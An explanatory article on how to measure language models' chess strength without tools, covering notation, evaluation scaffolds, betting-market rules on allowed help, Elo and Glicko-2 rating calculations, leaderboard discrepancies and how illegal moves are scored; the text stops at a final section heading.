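# How strong are language models at chess on their own? Measuring play without tools

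## What does it mean for a language model to play chess unaided?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models on enormous amounts of writing, and the models answer questions, write code and hold conversations by producing more text. Chess players have long recorded their games in letters and numbers, so anyone can type a move to a model and get a move back. After enough games against opponents of known strength, an evaluator can give the model a rating, the number chess players use to measure skill.

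Researchers have used chess to test machines before. Claude Shannon and Alan Turing wrote about chess programs in the 1950s, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 (Wen, Tang and Anderson, *ChessQA*, 2025). Specialised programs then became so much stronger than people that chess mostly fell out of use as a measure of progress. Language models revived that use because nobody had built them for chess. In August 2025 Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, held a knockout chess tournament between eight of them. Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) described the entrants as general-purpose tools for coding, writing and reasoning, far weaker than a purpose-built chess program.

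A chess score might indicate how well a model reasons in general, and there is a little evidence that it does. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) compared models' chess ratings with their scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, and found a correlation of 0.686. The comparison included at most eight models and the p-value was 0.089, so the link is only suggestive.

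A language model's chess rating means little unless we know what produced its moves. If the model can send the position to Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human, and copy out the answer, the rating measures whether the model can copy. A mediocre reasoner and a brilliant one would both get Stockfish's rating.

### Writing a position down

Take a common opening. White pushes the king's pawn two squares, Black does the same, and White brings out a knight. In PGN (Portable Game Notation), the standard text record of a game, the moves look like this:

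`1. e4 e5 2. Nf3`

A full PGN file also has a header above the moves, with the event, the players and usually the result. The record shows how the game got here, but a reader has to replay it to know where the pieces stand. FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation) describes the position itself, in one line:

`rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2`

The long first part describes the board row by row from Black's side to White's, with slashes between rows. Small letters are black pieces, capitals are white ones (n and N stand for knights, since k and K stand for kings), and digits count empty squares. So `pppp1ppp` is a row of black pawns with a gap where the e-pawn used to be, `4p3` has that pawn on e5, and `5N2` has the white knight on f3. After the board comes `b`, which means Black is to move. `KQkq` means both sides may still castle on either wing. The dash means no pawn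 can be captured en passant, the special capture of a pawn that has just advanced two squares. The `1` is the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the `2` is the move number. FEN doesn't record the game's history, so it can't show whether the same position has occurred before, which matters for draws by repetition.

A single move can be written in two notations. SAN (Standard Algebraic Notation) gives the piece and its destination, as in `Nf3`. UCI, named after the Universal Chess Interface that chess programs use to communicate, gives the starting square and the destination, as in `g1f3`. People read SAN, but how it writes a move depends on the position. If two knights can reach d2, the player has to write `Nbd2` or `Nfd2`, and checks and checkmates add a symbol at the end. Wen and colleagues chose UCI for their test because the string identifies the move without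 reference to the board, which lets a program mark answers by exact match.

### One move, step by step

Suppose the model has the black pieces in the position above. A scaffold, the software around the model, shows it the position and reads its reply. Kolasani and colleagues' scaffold opens with a prompt that casts the model as a professional chess player and offers three commands: one to see the board, one to see the legal moves, and one to make a move. The model responds by generating text. If it asks for the board, the scaffold sends back a diagram made of chess symbols, and the model generates again. At some point it writes `make_move b8c6`, which brings out the queen's knight.

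A parser, in this case simple string matching, finds the command and extracts the move. A rules library then checks that the move is legal (Wen and colleagues use one called python-chess) and works out the new position:

`r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 2 3`

The opponent, which can be a chess program, another model, a person, or a short script that picks moves at random, then replies, and the process repeats. Kolasani and colleagues start a new conversation for every move, so the model has no access on move 3 to its reasoning from move 2.

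Attempts commonly fail because the parser finds no command, as when the model writes a paragraph of commentary, or because the library rejects the move, as it does with `e5e4` here because White's own pawn is on e4. The scaffold then sends an error message and the model tries again, with up to three attempts in a turn and ten turns for a move, after which it loses the game. In a count covering 76 models, unusable commands made up 62.1% of the mistakes and illegal moves 37.9%. In games against a chess program, the model also lost if a reply took longer than ten minutes. A rating from such a setup therefore partly reflects how well the model follows the command format and how fast the server responds.

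Puzzle tests avoid most of this. Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a model one position, written in FEN, and usually calls the model only once per puzzle. The model doesn't have to keep track of a game, so its puzzle score doesn't measure how well it plays full games.

### What an engine does

A chess engine is a program built to play chess. It stores the position as data, lists every legal move, tries each one, lists every reply, and continues to some depth. Black has 29 legal moves in the position above, so the tree of possible lines grows fast. The engine scores the positions at the ends of these lines, usually in hundredths of a pawn, and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. Then it plays the move with the best outcome. Real engines prune this tree heavily and differ in how they score positions. Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero and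 AlphaZero (Google DeepMind's program, which learned by playing against itself) all combine search with neural networks that score positions.

Maia is a neural chess program trained, in several versions, to play the move that a human of a given rating would play, including mistakes. This makes it a useful opponent when an evaluator wants games that resemble human ones.

A language model has no move generator and no stored board. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text (a token), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Some models give a move almost immediately. In Kolasani and colleagues' games, GPT-4 produced about 8 tokens a move, barely more than the command itself. A reasoning model writes out working first, and OpenAI's o3 at medium effort averaged about 5,000 tokens a move. That working can contain candidate moves and the replies to them, so it can amount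 to a search in prose, though over far fewer positions than an engine would examine. Each position in the working exists only as the model's own description. If the model describes a captured bishop as still on the board, nothing corrects the error, because the rules library checks only the final move.

### Raw playing strength and the ladder of help

Raw playing strength is the rating a model earns when every move comes from text it generates itself, with no code, chess engine or lookup. The definition is about what comes out of the model. It leaves open what goes in, and here evaluators differ a great deal. Roughly from least help to most:

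1. Move history only. The model gets `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3` and has to work out the position. *ChessArena* (2025), another test in which models play full games, has a "Blindfold" format of this kind.
2. The FEN. The model no longer has to replay the game. *ChessArena* uses FEN in its "Bullet" format, which also forbids any written working.
3. A drawn board, eight lines of eight characters or symbols. This is easier to read down a column than a FEN, though it omits castling rights and whose turn it is unless the scaffold adds them.
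4. The legal-move list, all 29 entries of it in the example.
5. A retry after an error. The message itself can help: Kolasani and colleagues' scaffold includes the current FEN whenever it rejects an illegal move, even in experiments meant to test some other way of showing the board.
6. Notes carried between moves, so that a plan from move 12 is still there on move 13.
7. Parallel copies of the same model, which propose or compare moves.
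8. Code. The model writes and runs programs during the game.
9. An engine.

The order is not strict. Someone could reasonably put a retry below a legal-move list, and a drawn board contains less information than the FEN ranked below it. But there is a real jump near the top, between parallel copies and running code. Up to the parallel copies, every judgement about which move is better can still come from the model, but once code runs, those judgements can come from the code instead.

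### Where to draw the line

The strictest test gives the model only the move history. A model that wins this way has kept track of the pieces itself, as a blindfold player does. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have judged the position badly or lost track of a piece. Kolasani and colleagues give the model access to the board, arguing that human players and engines see it too. They leave out the move history, partly because Stockfish can choose a move without it, and partly because in early trials it lengthened the prompt and made some models worse at following instructions.

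It is also defensible to count play with a legal-move list and retries as unaided. Online chess sites refuse illegal moves from people too, and the list gives no advice, since it includes the blunders along with the best move. The list alone does not make a player strong. Kolasani and colleagues rated a player that picks at random from the legal moves at about −122, on a scale where the average Chess.com user is rated 611. They provided the list because too many models would otherwise have bunched together at the bottom. It can still keep a model from losing by illegal moves, so any description of the rating should mention it.

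It is harder to say whether a model that uses parallel copies of itself is playing unaided. One can argue that it is, because every copy has the same weights (the numbers set by training, which make up the whole model), so the group contains no information that a single copy lacks. Kolasani and colleagues tested such a group using OpenAI's o4-mini. Three or five copies at low thinking effort each proposed a reply, and another copy at medium effort produced the final one. The group with three proposers did slightly better than a single o4-mini at medium effort, and the group with five did slightly worse. This was one small experiment without tree search, but it gave no sign that adding copies makes a weak player strong.

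The score of a system that mixes different models, however, does not show how well any one of them plays unaided. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 32.3% against the random mover, where 50% means an equal number of wins and losses. Only 62.4% of its games reached a natural end. When Kolasani and colleagues combined it with OpenAI models that were weaker at reasoning but better at following instructions, the system scored 62.9% and every game reached a natural end.

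Letting a model write and run a chess program measures something different from how well the model plays unaided. Writing the program is also one of the model's abilities, and a test of what an AI agent can achieve with a computer should allow it. But once the program is written, it chooses the same moves as it would if a person had written it, and the model's own knowledge of chess no longer affects the games.

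Raw playing strength can therefore include help from copies of the model, but not from code. The help the term allows can still change the rating, so a rating should come with a list of the help the model had.

### Hard cases from the betting markets

The most disputed rules on this subject come from Manifold, a site where users bet play money on the answers to questions. Whoever opens a question writes its rules and decides the outcome, and bettors are good at finding loopholes.

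Manifold's *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess* requires a model to beat a grandmaster rated 2700 or higher by the end of 2028, with the two sides exchanging moves in standard notation. Its creator, a user called MP, wants to find out whether a general intelligence can play chess without being designed for it. The model may write out reasoning of any length but may not consult an engine or a database of games. In September 2025 MP added that a model may run parallel copies of itself to evaluate moves or carry out a tree search. In December MP ruled out a model that programs its own engine and plays the engine's moves.

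So a search by copies of the model counts as unaided play, because each judgement of a position comes from the model's weights. A search in Python doesn't count, even if it arrives at the same move, because it uses a formula to judge positions.

The distinction is harder to draw when a program organises the copies. Manifold's *By when will LLM chess bots beat other engines?*, which is about beating Stockfish, permits search as long as the language model evaluates every position in it. Ordinary code could then generate the moves, store the search tree, compare the values and choose the move. From the example position, looking two half-moves ahead takes 29 black moves times about 30 white replies, or close to 900 calls to the model. The result is an engine that uses a language model for scoring, and the market's rules include a comparison to AlphaZero. Its rating would not measure raw playing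 strength, because code makes the final choice. MP's copies qualify only if the model's own text coordinates them.

Manifold also has a duplicate of MP's question, under the same title, with a blunter rule that bans any computation outside the language model, such as a calculator or a Python script. Banning a calculator makes some sense because adding up the value of the pieces is part of judging a position. The duplicate's creator allows a scratchpad and calls to other copies of the model, but forbids putting an opening book (a table of recommended early moves) or an evaluation function in the prompt.

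The same creator leans towards letting software restrict the model's output to legal moves. This is in tension with the rule, because something outside the model has to compute which moves are legal. Taken literally, the rule would even ban the program that updates the board after each move. The workable version is narrower and bans only outside help in choosing between legal moves. It allows software that restricts the model to legal moves but rules out an opening book.

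Manifold's *Which of these Language Models will beat me at chess?* is a clear example of unaided play. Its creator, who has a rating of about 1900 from FIDE, the international chess federation, personally plays new models. On every turn, the model gets the PGN (the record of moves) and the FEN (the current position), and it has no time limit. It loses if it uses an external tool or makes three illegal moves, though ambiguous notation such as `Nd2` for `Nbd2` doesn't count as an illegal move. A win under those rules would be evidence of the model's own playing strength, provided it really used no tools.

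A commenter on MP's market described the hardest case for this definition, a language model with a chess engine encoded by hand into its layers. The model would consult nothing outside itself and would generate every move as text, so the definition would credit it with enormous raw playing strength even though its play would be worthless as evidence of general reasoning.

The markets handle this with separate rules on which models may enter. The 1900-rated player accepts only general models that can write human language and code. The Stockfish market accepts a general model with extra chess training but not one trained on chess alone. In the duplicate of MP's question, a chess-specialised part of a network must also understand a human language, and a system that just routes chess questions to a separately trained chess model probably won't count. These rules concern where the skill came from,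 which doesn't matter for raw playing strength. Raw strength concerns only what produced the moves, so a general model that a company had trained on millions of chess games could have plenty of it.

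## How are game results turned into a rating?

A finished chess game gives an evaluator only a win, a draw or a loss. To turn a list of these results into a rating like 1746, almost everyone uses a formula that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for human players, or one derived from it.

### The Elo formula

Count a win as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If a player rated R meets an opponent rated R₁, Elo's formula predicts an average score of

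`E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₁ − R) / 400))`

Two players with equal ratings should each score 0.5 per game. A player rated 100 points higher than the opponent should score 0.64, one rated 200 points higher 0.76, and one rated 400 points higher 0.91, which is ten times the opponent's score. The 400 in the formula is a convention that sets the size of a rating point.

The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so adding 500 to every rating would leave every prediction the same. Game results can therefore show that one player is 200 points better than another, but not whether their ratings are 1000 and 1200 or 1500 and 1700. Evaluators settle this with an anchor, an opponent whose rating they fix in advance.

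To rate a new player against an anchor, turn the formula around. S is the score fraction, meaning points divided by games:

`rating = anchor + 400 × log10(S / (1 − S))`

Suppose a model plays 30 games against an anchor rated 1816, with 9 wins, 6 draws and 15 losses. It scores 12 points from 30 games, so S = 0.40. S/(1 − S) is 0.667, its base-10 logarithm is −0.176, and 400 times that is −70. Adding −70 to the anchor's rating gives the model a rating of about 1746.

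This is a performance rating, which is calculated once over all the games. Chess federations mostly update a player's rating after each game or event instead, changing it by K × (S − E), where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. That works for people who play for years, but over a short match the result depends heavily on K and on the starting rating. For example, if the model above starts at 1500 and scores a steady 0.4 per game, its rating after 30 games is about 1570 if K is 10 and about 1690 if K is 40.

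In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) found this problem in a published result. ChessLLM is a language model with extra chess training. Its developers rated it through 100-game matches against weak settings of Stockfish, updating the rating after each game, but did not disclose the K-factor. Tang gives the model a performance rating of 1530 for those matches, which differs from the developers' own figure.

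### What 30 games can show

A model that scores 0.40 over 30 games might score 0.50 over the next 30 through luck alone. The margin of error is calculated from the variance of the individual results. In the example, the average of the squared results is (9 × 1 + 6 × 0.25)/30 = 0.35, and subtracting 0.40² leaves a variance of 0.19. The standard error of S is √(0.19/30), about 0.080, so the 95% interval for S is 0.244 to 0.556. The rating formula converts this to a rating between about 1620 and 1855, which means the model could be a little stronger than the anchor or nearly 200 points weaker.

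Kolasani and colleagues calculate the rating's uncertainty slightly differently. Each game adds E(1 − E) × (ln 10/400)² to a total called the Fisher information, and the standard error of the rating is one divided by the square root of that total. For the example, this gives 1746 ± 127. The interval is a bit wider because E(1 − E) is the variance of a game's result when only wins and losses are possible, and draws reduce that variance.

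The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a technical report on a neural network built only for chess, gives the margin as about ±70 points after 100 games and ±21 after 2,000. Playing thousands of games takes far more compute for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens a move than for a small network, which is why many published ratings of language models rest on a few dozen games or fewer. With 30 games each, two models would need ratings roughly 170 points apart for the difference to be distinguishable from noise.

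The calculation also assumes that the games are independent. If a model and an engine both always choose the same move in the same position, they will play the same game 30 times in a 30-game match. Kolasani and colleagues checked whether their opponent, a commercial engine called Dragon, varied its play. They ran 1,000 games between its two lowest levels and found that the games varied a good deal in length and material. Badanin faced the repetition problem with two networks that always play their most likely move, and so started their games from different book openings, each played twice with the colours swapped.

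A margin of this kind does not cover errors in the anchor's rating. If the true rating of the opponent in the example is 1750, the model's is about 1680, and the interval moves down with it.

### Lopsided scores and the need for several opponents

If the model wins 29 of its 30 games and loses one, the formula puts it 585 points above the anchor. If the loss were a draw, the model would be 708 points above. That extra half point in the score raises the rating by 123 points, compared with about 12 near an even score. If the model wins all 30 games, S/(1 − S) requires dividing by zero, so the formula gives no finite rating. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the public ranking that goes with Kolasani and colleagues' work, leaves the rating blank for a model that has won or lost every game.

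We learn almost nothing about whether a player is a master or a grandmaster from a win against a beginner, because either would almost always win. Fisher information measures how much each game helps us estimate a rating. A game that the model has an even chance of winning adds 0.25 to the total, and a game in which its expected score is 3% adds 0.029, about an eighth as much.

Since nobody knows a new model's strength beforehand, the practical answer is to use opponents at several levels and combine the results. Kolasani and colleagues look for the single rating R at which the model's total expected score, added up over all its games, equals the score it really made. Games against a badly matched opponent hardly affect the answer, and games against a close match dominate it. They then add 35 points because their models always have the black pieces, and White scores about 54% between equal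 players. (By the formula above 54% is nearer 28 points, but the difference is small.)

Playing several opponents also shows whether a single rating can describe the player. At low thinking effort, OpenAI's o3 scored 71.9% against Dragon's level 5, nominally rated 750, and 3.0% against level 10, nominally rated 1375. With the 35 points added, the first result alone implies a rating of about 948, and the second alone about 806. The combined rating was 758, lower than either, which can only happen if o3 did worse against levels 1 to 4 than a player rated 758 should.

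One possible reason is the time limit on replies. o3 loses the game if it times out, whether the engine is weak or strong, so time-outs lower its score most against opponents it would otherwise beat. The nominal ratings of the engine's levels could also be wrong. Either way, o3's estimated rating depends on which levels an evaluator picks, and the margin of error doesn't account for this.

### Glicko-2 and the chessbenchllm leaderboard

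Ratings are harder to estimate when models also play each other, because their opponents' ratings are uncertain too. Glicko-2, a rating system by the statistician Mark Glickman, accounts for this by tracking each player's rating, a rating deviation (RD) that measures how uncertain the rating is, and a volatility that measures how erratic the player's results are. The 95% interval is the rating plus or minus about two RDs.

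The expected score is Elo's formula with the rating difference multiplied by a factor g:

`g = 1 / √(1 + 3(q × RD)² / π²)`, where q = ln 10 / 400 and RD is the opponent's

If the opponent's rating is exact, g is 1 and the formula is Elo's. If the opponent is a newcomer with an RD of 350, g is about 0.67, so the system treats the result as weaker evidence. After a batch of games the player's own RD shrinks:

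`1/RD_new² = 1/RD_old² + q² × (sum of g² × E(1 − E) over the games)`

The last term is the Fisher information again, reduced when opponents' ratings are uncertain. The rating then changes by q × RD_new² times the sum of g × (S − E), so a few surprising results move it a lot when the player's RD is large and very little when it is small. Before these steps, the system widens the old RD slightly to account for volatility, and widens it more for players with erratic results.

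A public leaderboard called chessbenchllm rates language models this way. New models start at 1500 with a high RD and play both engines and each other. Four anchors hold the scale in place:

- a random mover, set at 400
- Maia-1100, set at 1628
- Maia-1900, a stronger sibling, set at 1816
- Eubos, an engine that searches, set at 2357

The two Maias and Eubos have ratings from Lichess, a free chess site, where each has played thousands of games at slow ("Classical") time controls. These ratings are a better basis than an engine maker's estimate. The live ratings can drift a little, but chessbenchllm uses fixed copies of them. Eubos also needs a fixed clock (15 minutes a game plus 10 seconds a move), since an engine that searches gets stronger with more time.

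The leaderboard's creator assigned the random mover a rating of 400, without measuring it, because Lichess never shows a lower rating. There is no anchor between 400 and 1628, where many language models fall. A model rated 500 should score about 0.15% against Maia-1100, so games between them provide almost no evidence of the model's strength. Its rating depends instead on games against the random mover and other models, and therefore partly on the assigned 400.

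Unlike Lichess, chessbenchllm by its own description has no rating floor, so that weak models don't all cluster at the minimum. Some of its ratings are therefore negative, which is possible because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A model rated −200 should score about 3% against the random mover, and a model can score that low by losing games through illegal moves. There may still be a floor in practice, because three models with quite different records are all rated exactly −500.

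Glicko-2 always produces a rating, even where Elo's formula gives none, because it counts the starting rating as evidence. DeepSeek-R1 lost all five of its games on chessbenchllm and has a rating of −48, but the useful part of its entry is the interval, which runs from −642 to 545.

The leaderboard also estimates a FIDE rating for models with Lichess ratings between 1715 and 2500. It bases the conversion on a survey by the chess improvement site ChessGoals that compared players' ratings on the two scales. Maia-1900's 1816, for example, becomes about 1560. But the survey covered people, and a language model may not play as well over the board as a person with the same Lichess rating. The FIDE column is therefore a rough translation for human readers rather than a measurement.

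### Weakened engines

At full strength, Stockfish beats every language model every time, and a rating can't be calculated from a score of zero. Evaluators therefore weaken it, most simply by cutting its thinking time or the number of moves it looks ahead. Stockfish also has a Skill Level setting from 0 to 20. Below 20, it searches as usual but keeps several candidate moves and sometimes plays a weaker one, with more randomness at lower levels. Another setting, UCI_Elo, takes a target rating and converts it into a skill level.

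Badanin rated the CHSM8 network at 1837 by playing it against Stockfish set to 2000. Against that opponent, a rating of 1837 corresponds to a score of about 28%. He describes Stockfish's UCI_Elo scale as a reproducible calibration between engines and says it is neither a FIDE nor a Lichess rating, so 1837 doesn't mean that the network would play evenly with a club player of that rating.

Dragon's levels have the same limitation. Kolasani and colleagues rate level 1 at 250 on Chess.com's scale and add 125 for each further level, following an estimate in the engine's accompanying notes. The even steps suggest that the figures are rounded.

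A weakened engine also makes different mistakes from a weak person. Tang gave Stockfish at Skill Level 0, the lowest, 300 puzzles with a forced checkmate in one, two or three moves. Searching 20 half-moves deep, it found every move of the solution in 63.7% of them, while few beginners see a mate in three. But the engine's deliberate mistakes can come anywhere, so it may play like a master for five moves and then give away a rook. Beginners don't usually do that, because their mistakes cluster where the position is difficult.

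The rating formula assumes that strength is a single quantity, so only the size of the rating gap affects the expected score. But a model that plays safe moves and waits for blunders might do better against a weakened engine than against a person with the same rating, while a model that overlooks mating attacks might do worse. The creator of chessbenchllm expects language models to score below their ratings against people, because people can find a systematic weakness and keep exploiting it. The leaderboard has no games against people to test this prediction.

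Maia is meant to get around this by making human-looking mistakes, but its nominal ratings are a poor guide to its strength. On Lichess the two Maias are 188 points apart, though they are named for ratings 800 points apart, and Maia-1100 plays more than 500 points above the players it imitates. This may be partly because a network that always plays the most popular move leaves out each individual's odd blunders. Badanin cites earlier work in which networks trained to imitate people outplayed them in this way.

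### The same model on different scales

A rating pool is the set of players whose games define a rating scale. The same player can have different ratings in different pools even when no one has made a mistake, and for language models the differences are large.

The most puzzling figures come from a benchmark at chessbench.ai, and they come secondhand. *ChessBench* (2026) is a summary of that benchmark's results which Anthropic's model Claude wrote in July 2026. It gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a rating of 1149 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a rating of 1119. Those numbers need confirming against the benchmark itself before anyone relies on them. (The names are a nuisance: chessbenchllm is a separate project, and so is the ChessBench of Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), a collection of 10 million games with Stockfish's evaluations.)

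The *ChessArena* figures below come from Wizwand's *Chess Playing on Maia 1100*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results.

| Player | Kolasani and colleagues | chessbenchllm | ChessArena | ChessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | −122 | 400 (assigned) | – | – |
| Maia-1100 | – | 1628 (fixed) | 1979 | – |
| o3 | 758 (low effort) | 1334 | 1436 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 1148 (high effort) | – | 1029 |
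| GPT-5.5 | – | 378 to 523, by effort | – | 1119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 2037 to 2178, by effort | – | 1149 |

o3 is rated 758 in one column and 1334 in the next, but the two scales have different zeros. Kolasani and colleagues used Chess.com ratings and found a rating of −122 for the random mover by playing it 1,000 times against each of Dragon's four lowest levels. On chessbenchllm, the random mover is assigned 400. Measured from the random mover, o3 is 880 points up in Kolasani and colleagues' pool and 934 points up on chessbenchllm, so the gap shrinks from 576 points to 54. Some of that agreement may be luck, since the 400 was assigned, o3's interval on chessbenchllm runs from 1079 to 1589, and the thinking effort may not have been the same.

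Maia-1100 is 543 points ahead of o3 on ChessArena and 294 points ahead on chessbenchllm. The difference between these leads may be only noise, because o3's ChessArena rating comes from eight games and has an RD of 208, so its interval extends about 400 points in each direction.

Noise can't explain the last two rows. On *ChessBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 are 30 rating points apart, which implies Gemini would score 54% against GPT-5.5. On chessbenchllm they are at least 1,500 apart, and a gap of 1,500 implies GPT-5.5 would score about one point in 5,600 games. Adding a constant to every rating can't explain the difference either, because it leaves the gap between the two models unchanged.

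The arbitrary rating of 400 for the random mover could also stretch or squeeze the bottom of chessbenchllm's scale, so the 1,500 is not a precise figure. But stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the players, and the two tests order the models differently. *ChessBench* puts GPT-5.5 ahead of GPT-5.4 by 90 points, while chessbenchllm puts GPT-5.4 at high effort more than 600 points ahead of every version of GPT-5.5, with intervals that don't come close to overlapping. If the *ChessBench* figures are right, either the models played differently in the two tests or the rules scored the same play differently.

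Illegal moves are an obvious possible explanation. ChessBench publishes a "coherence" score, which multiplies the share of moves that are legal by the share of games with no illegal moves. Gemini scores 0.81, GPT-5.4 scores 0.915 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.89. We can estimate the same score from the share of legal first attempts on chessbenchllm, assuming that games last 40 moves and illegal moves occur at random. Gemini's 99.5% at medium effort gives 0.81 and GPT-5.4's 99.7% at high effort gives 0.88, both close to the ChessBench values. GPT-5.5's 97% to 98% gives 0.26 to 0.44, far below its ChessBench score of 0.89.

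GPT-5.5 seems to have made illegal moves far less often on ChessBench than on chessbenchllm, while the other two models behaved about the same on both. The prompt, the thinking effort or the company serving the model could each be responsible. On chessbenchllm, a model gets the FEN, a drawn board, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. The ChessBench summary doesn't give these details about its prompt, so the cause remains unknown. Finding it would require running the models through both setups against the same anchors.

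Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 still needs explaining. It is about 1,000 points on one scale and 120 on the other, although both models play legally about as often in each test. The forfeit rule might explain some of this difference. chessbenchllm allows one retry after an illegal move. If ChessBench ends the game at the first illegal move, as the summary assumes, Gemini could forfeit up to 19% of its games. A player that forfeits 19% of its games can't score above 81% against any opponent, which by Elo's formula caps its rating at about 250 points above that opponent's.

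## How should illegal moves count?

Gemini 3.1 Pro plays legal moves about 99.5% of the time, but it can still forfeit nearly a fifth of its games or almost none, depending on the forfeit rule. The choice of rule matters more for models that make illegal moves more often.

With Black to move after `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3`, a model might write a paragraph of commentary and never name a move. This is a format failure, and we learn almost nothing from it about the model's chess. The model might instead reply with the illegal `e5e4`, which suggests that it failed to track a pawn's position or to apply the rules for pawn moves. Or it might reply `d8g5`, a legal but bad move that the opponent can punish by taking the queen with the knight on f3, so the evaluator needs no special rule for it.

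The line between unreadable and illegal moves depends partly on the parser. *ChessArena*'s parser looks for a move in UCI notation and falls back on SAN if it finds none. A parser that accepted only UCI would reject `Nc6` as unreadable, even though the move is legal here.

### The rules in use

The harshest rule ends the game at the first illegal move. Human players could lose this way in rapid and blitz until the start of 2018, when FIDE brought those games into line with classical chess, according to the Chess.com article *New FIDE Laws Of Chess For Blitz Rapid Still Not Perfect*. Under FIDE's *Article 7*, a player's first illegal move now gives the opponent two extra minutes, and the second loses the game (or draws it, if the opponent couldn't deliver checkmate by any legal sequence of moves). An illegal move counts only once the player has pressed the clock, as ChessBase's *Illegal moves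 and irregularities* explains, so the equivalent for a model is an illegal move in its final answer, not one in its working. Evaluators who use either rule are testing whether the model can play a whole game legally.

Many tests of language models allow retries, so a model forfeits only if it fails several times in a row. *ChessArena* allows five retries. Allowing retries measures whether the model can correct a mistake after a warning, and a low forfeit rate can hide many mistakes.

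An evaluator can also keep the game going by playing a random legal move for the model. A reader commenting on Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* quotes the blogger Dynomight's method of giving OpenAI's models up to ten attempts and then picking a legal move at random. No game ends in a forfeit this way, but the rating reflects both the model's moves and the random ones. If the model fails mostly in complicated positions, the random moves come where a bad move does the most damage.

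For open models, which Dynomight could run with more control, the same comment describes a grammar, a set of rules that restricts what text a model can generate. At each step, the grammar blocks every token that can't lead to a legal move, and the model chooses among the rest. This is meant to measure only how well the model chooses between legal moves, but it can distort that choice. Suppose a model gives 59% probability to an illegal knight move, 1% to a legal knight move and 40% to a good bishop move. Both knight moves start with `N` in SAN, so a model that always writes its most likely token will write `N`. The grammar then allows only the legal knight move, even though the bishop move was 40 times as likely. Comparing the probabilities of complete legal moves would avoid this.

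The last option is to put the list of legal moves in the prompt. The model then has to choose a move and copy it correctly, but this takes no knowledge of how the pieces move. The same commenter on the Hackaday article warned that legal moves taken from Stockfish's analysis could be sorted from best to worst, so a model that tends to pick early entries would look strong unless the list is shuffled.

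### What a forfeit rule does to 40 moves

Suppose a game takes 40 moves, and each attempt is legal with probability p regardless of what happened before. The chance of a game with no illegal moves is

`p^40`

and the chance of at most one is

`p^40 + 40 × (1 − p) × p^39`

If the model gets one retry on every move, it forfeits only by failing twice in a row, so its chance of avoiding a forfeit is

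`(1 − (1 − p)²)^40`

Here is how often a model avoids a forfeit under each rule:

| Rule | 99.5% legal | 95% legal |
|---|---|---|
| First illegal move loses | 82% | 13% |
| Second illegal move of the game loses | 98% | 40% |
| Third illegal move of the game loses | 99.9% | 68% |
| One retry on every move | 99.9% | 90% |

Counting the chance that the replacement for an illegal move is also illegal would lower the 40% to about 39%. The second row is FIDE's rule, and the third is the one the 1900-rated player on Manifold uses. An evaluator who allows "one retry" should say whether that means one per move or one per game, because the 95% model avoids a forfeit in 90% of games with one retry per move but only 40% with one per game.

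These differences can change which model ranks higher. Suppose Model A plays legal moves 99.5% of the time and Model B 95% of the time. Against the same opponent, in games without a forfeit, Model A scores 40% and Model B 70%. With one retry per move, Model A scores 40% overall and Model B 63%. If the first illegal move loses the game, Model A scores 33% and Model B 9%. By Elo's formula, the stricter rule lowers Model B's rating by about 500 points, although it chooses the same moves.

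### Why mistakes come in bunches

Real mistakes are not independent. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, a set of planning and game tests, had 14 models play chess against each other, four games to a pair. Every model got the legal-move list, and a model lost only if it made ten illegal moves in a single turn. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini made 0.172 illegal moves per turn. If its attempts were independent, it would fail ten times in a row about twice in 100 million turns. It lost 38.9% of its games that way. (The published table labels these numbers as percentages, but they have to be fractions, since nobody can lose 0.389% of a few dozen games.)

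Each of those losses adds ten illegal moves to the count. If GPT-4o-mini's games lasted about 23 turns on average, the turns that ended those games would account for nearly all its illegal moves. It apparently played legally most of the time, then reached a position it had misread and couldn't find a legal move. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B made more illegal moves per turn (0.265) but lost only 6.9% of its games through them, so it must have corrected itself far more often.

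*ChessArena* found that when the model can see the board, illegal moves become less common as games go on, falling from 5.4% of replies in the first 40 moves to 1.4% between moves 120 and 160. They were also more common in positions with more than 30 legal moves (4.8%) than in positions with 10 to 20 (2.1%). This may explain part of the fall, because endgames have fewer pieces and usually fewer legal moves. Some of the fall is probably survivorship, because a model that makes many illegal moves forfeits long before move 120.

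Reasoning models that see only the moves have more trouble playing legally in long games. In *ChessArena*'s blindfold test, DeepSeek-R1's legal replies came after 72 turns of conversation on average and its illegal ones after 112. For o3 the figures were 88 and 129. Rebuilding the board from the moves is very hard for some of these models. DeepSeek-R1 got 5 out of 100 positions right when asked to write out the whole board. Game length made no difference for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. It often skipped the reconstruction and moved a piece from the square where its own last move had ended.

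When illegal moves cluster in certain games, the immediate-loss rule is less harsh than it appears in the table, and retries help less. Suppose 5% of a model's moves are illegal, and all of them come in a quarter of its games, where the rate is 20%. The model then completes 75% of its games without an illegal move, compared with 13% if the illegal moves were spread evenly. One retry per move raises this only to about 80%, compared with 90% for an even spread, and even that assumes a retry is as likely to be legal as the first attempt.

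### ChessArena with and without the list

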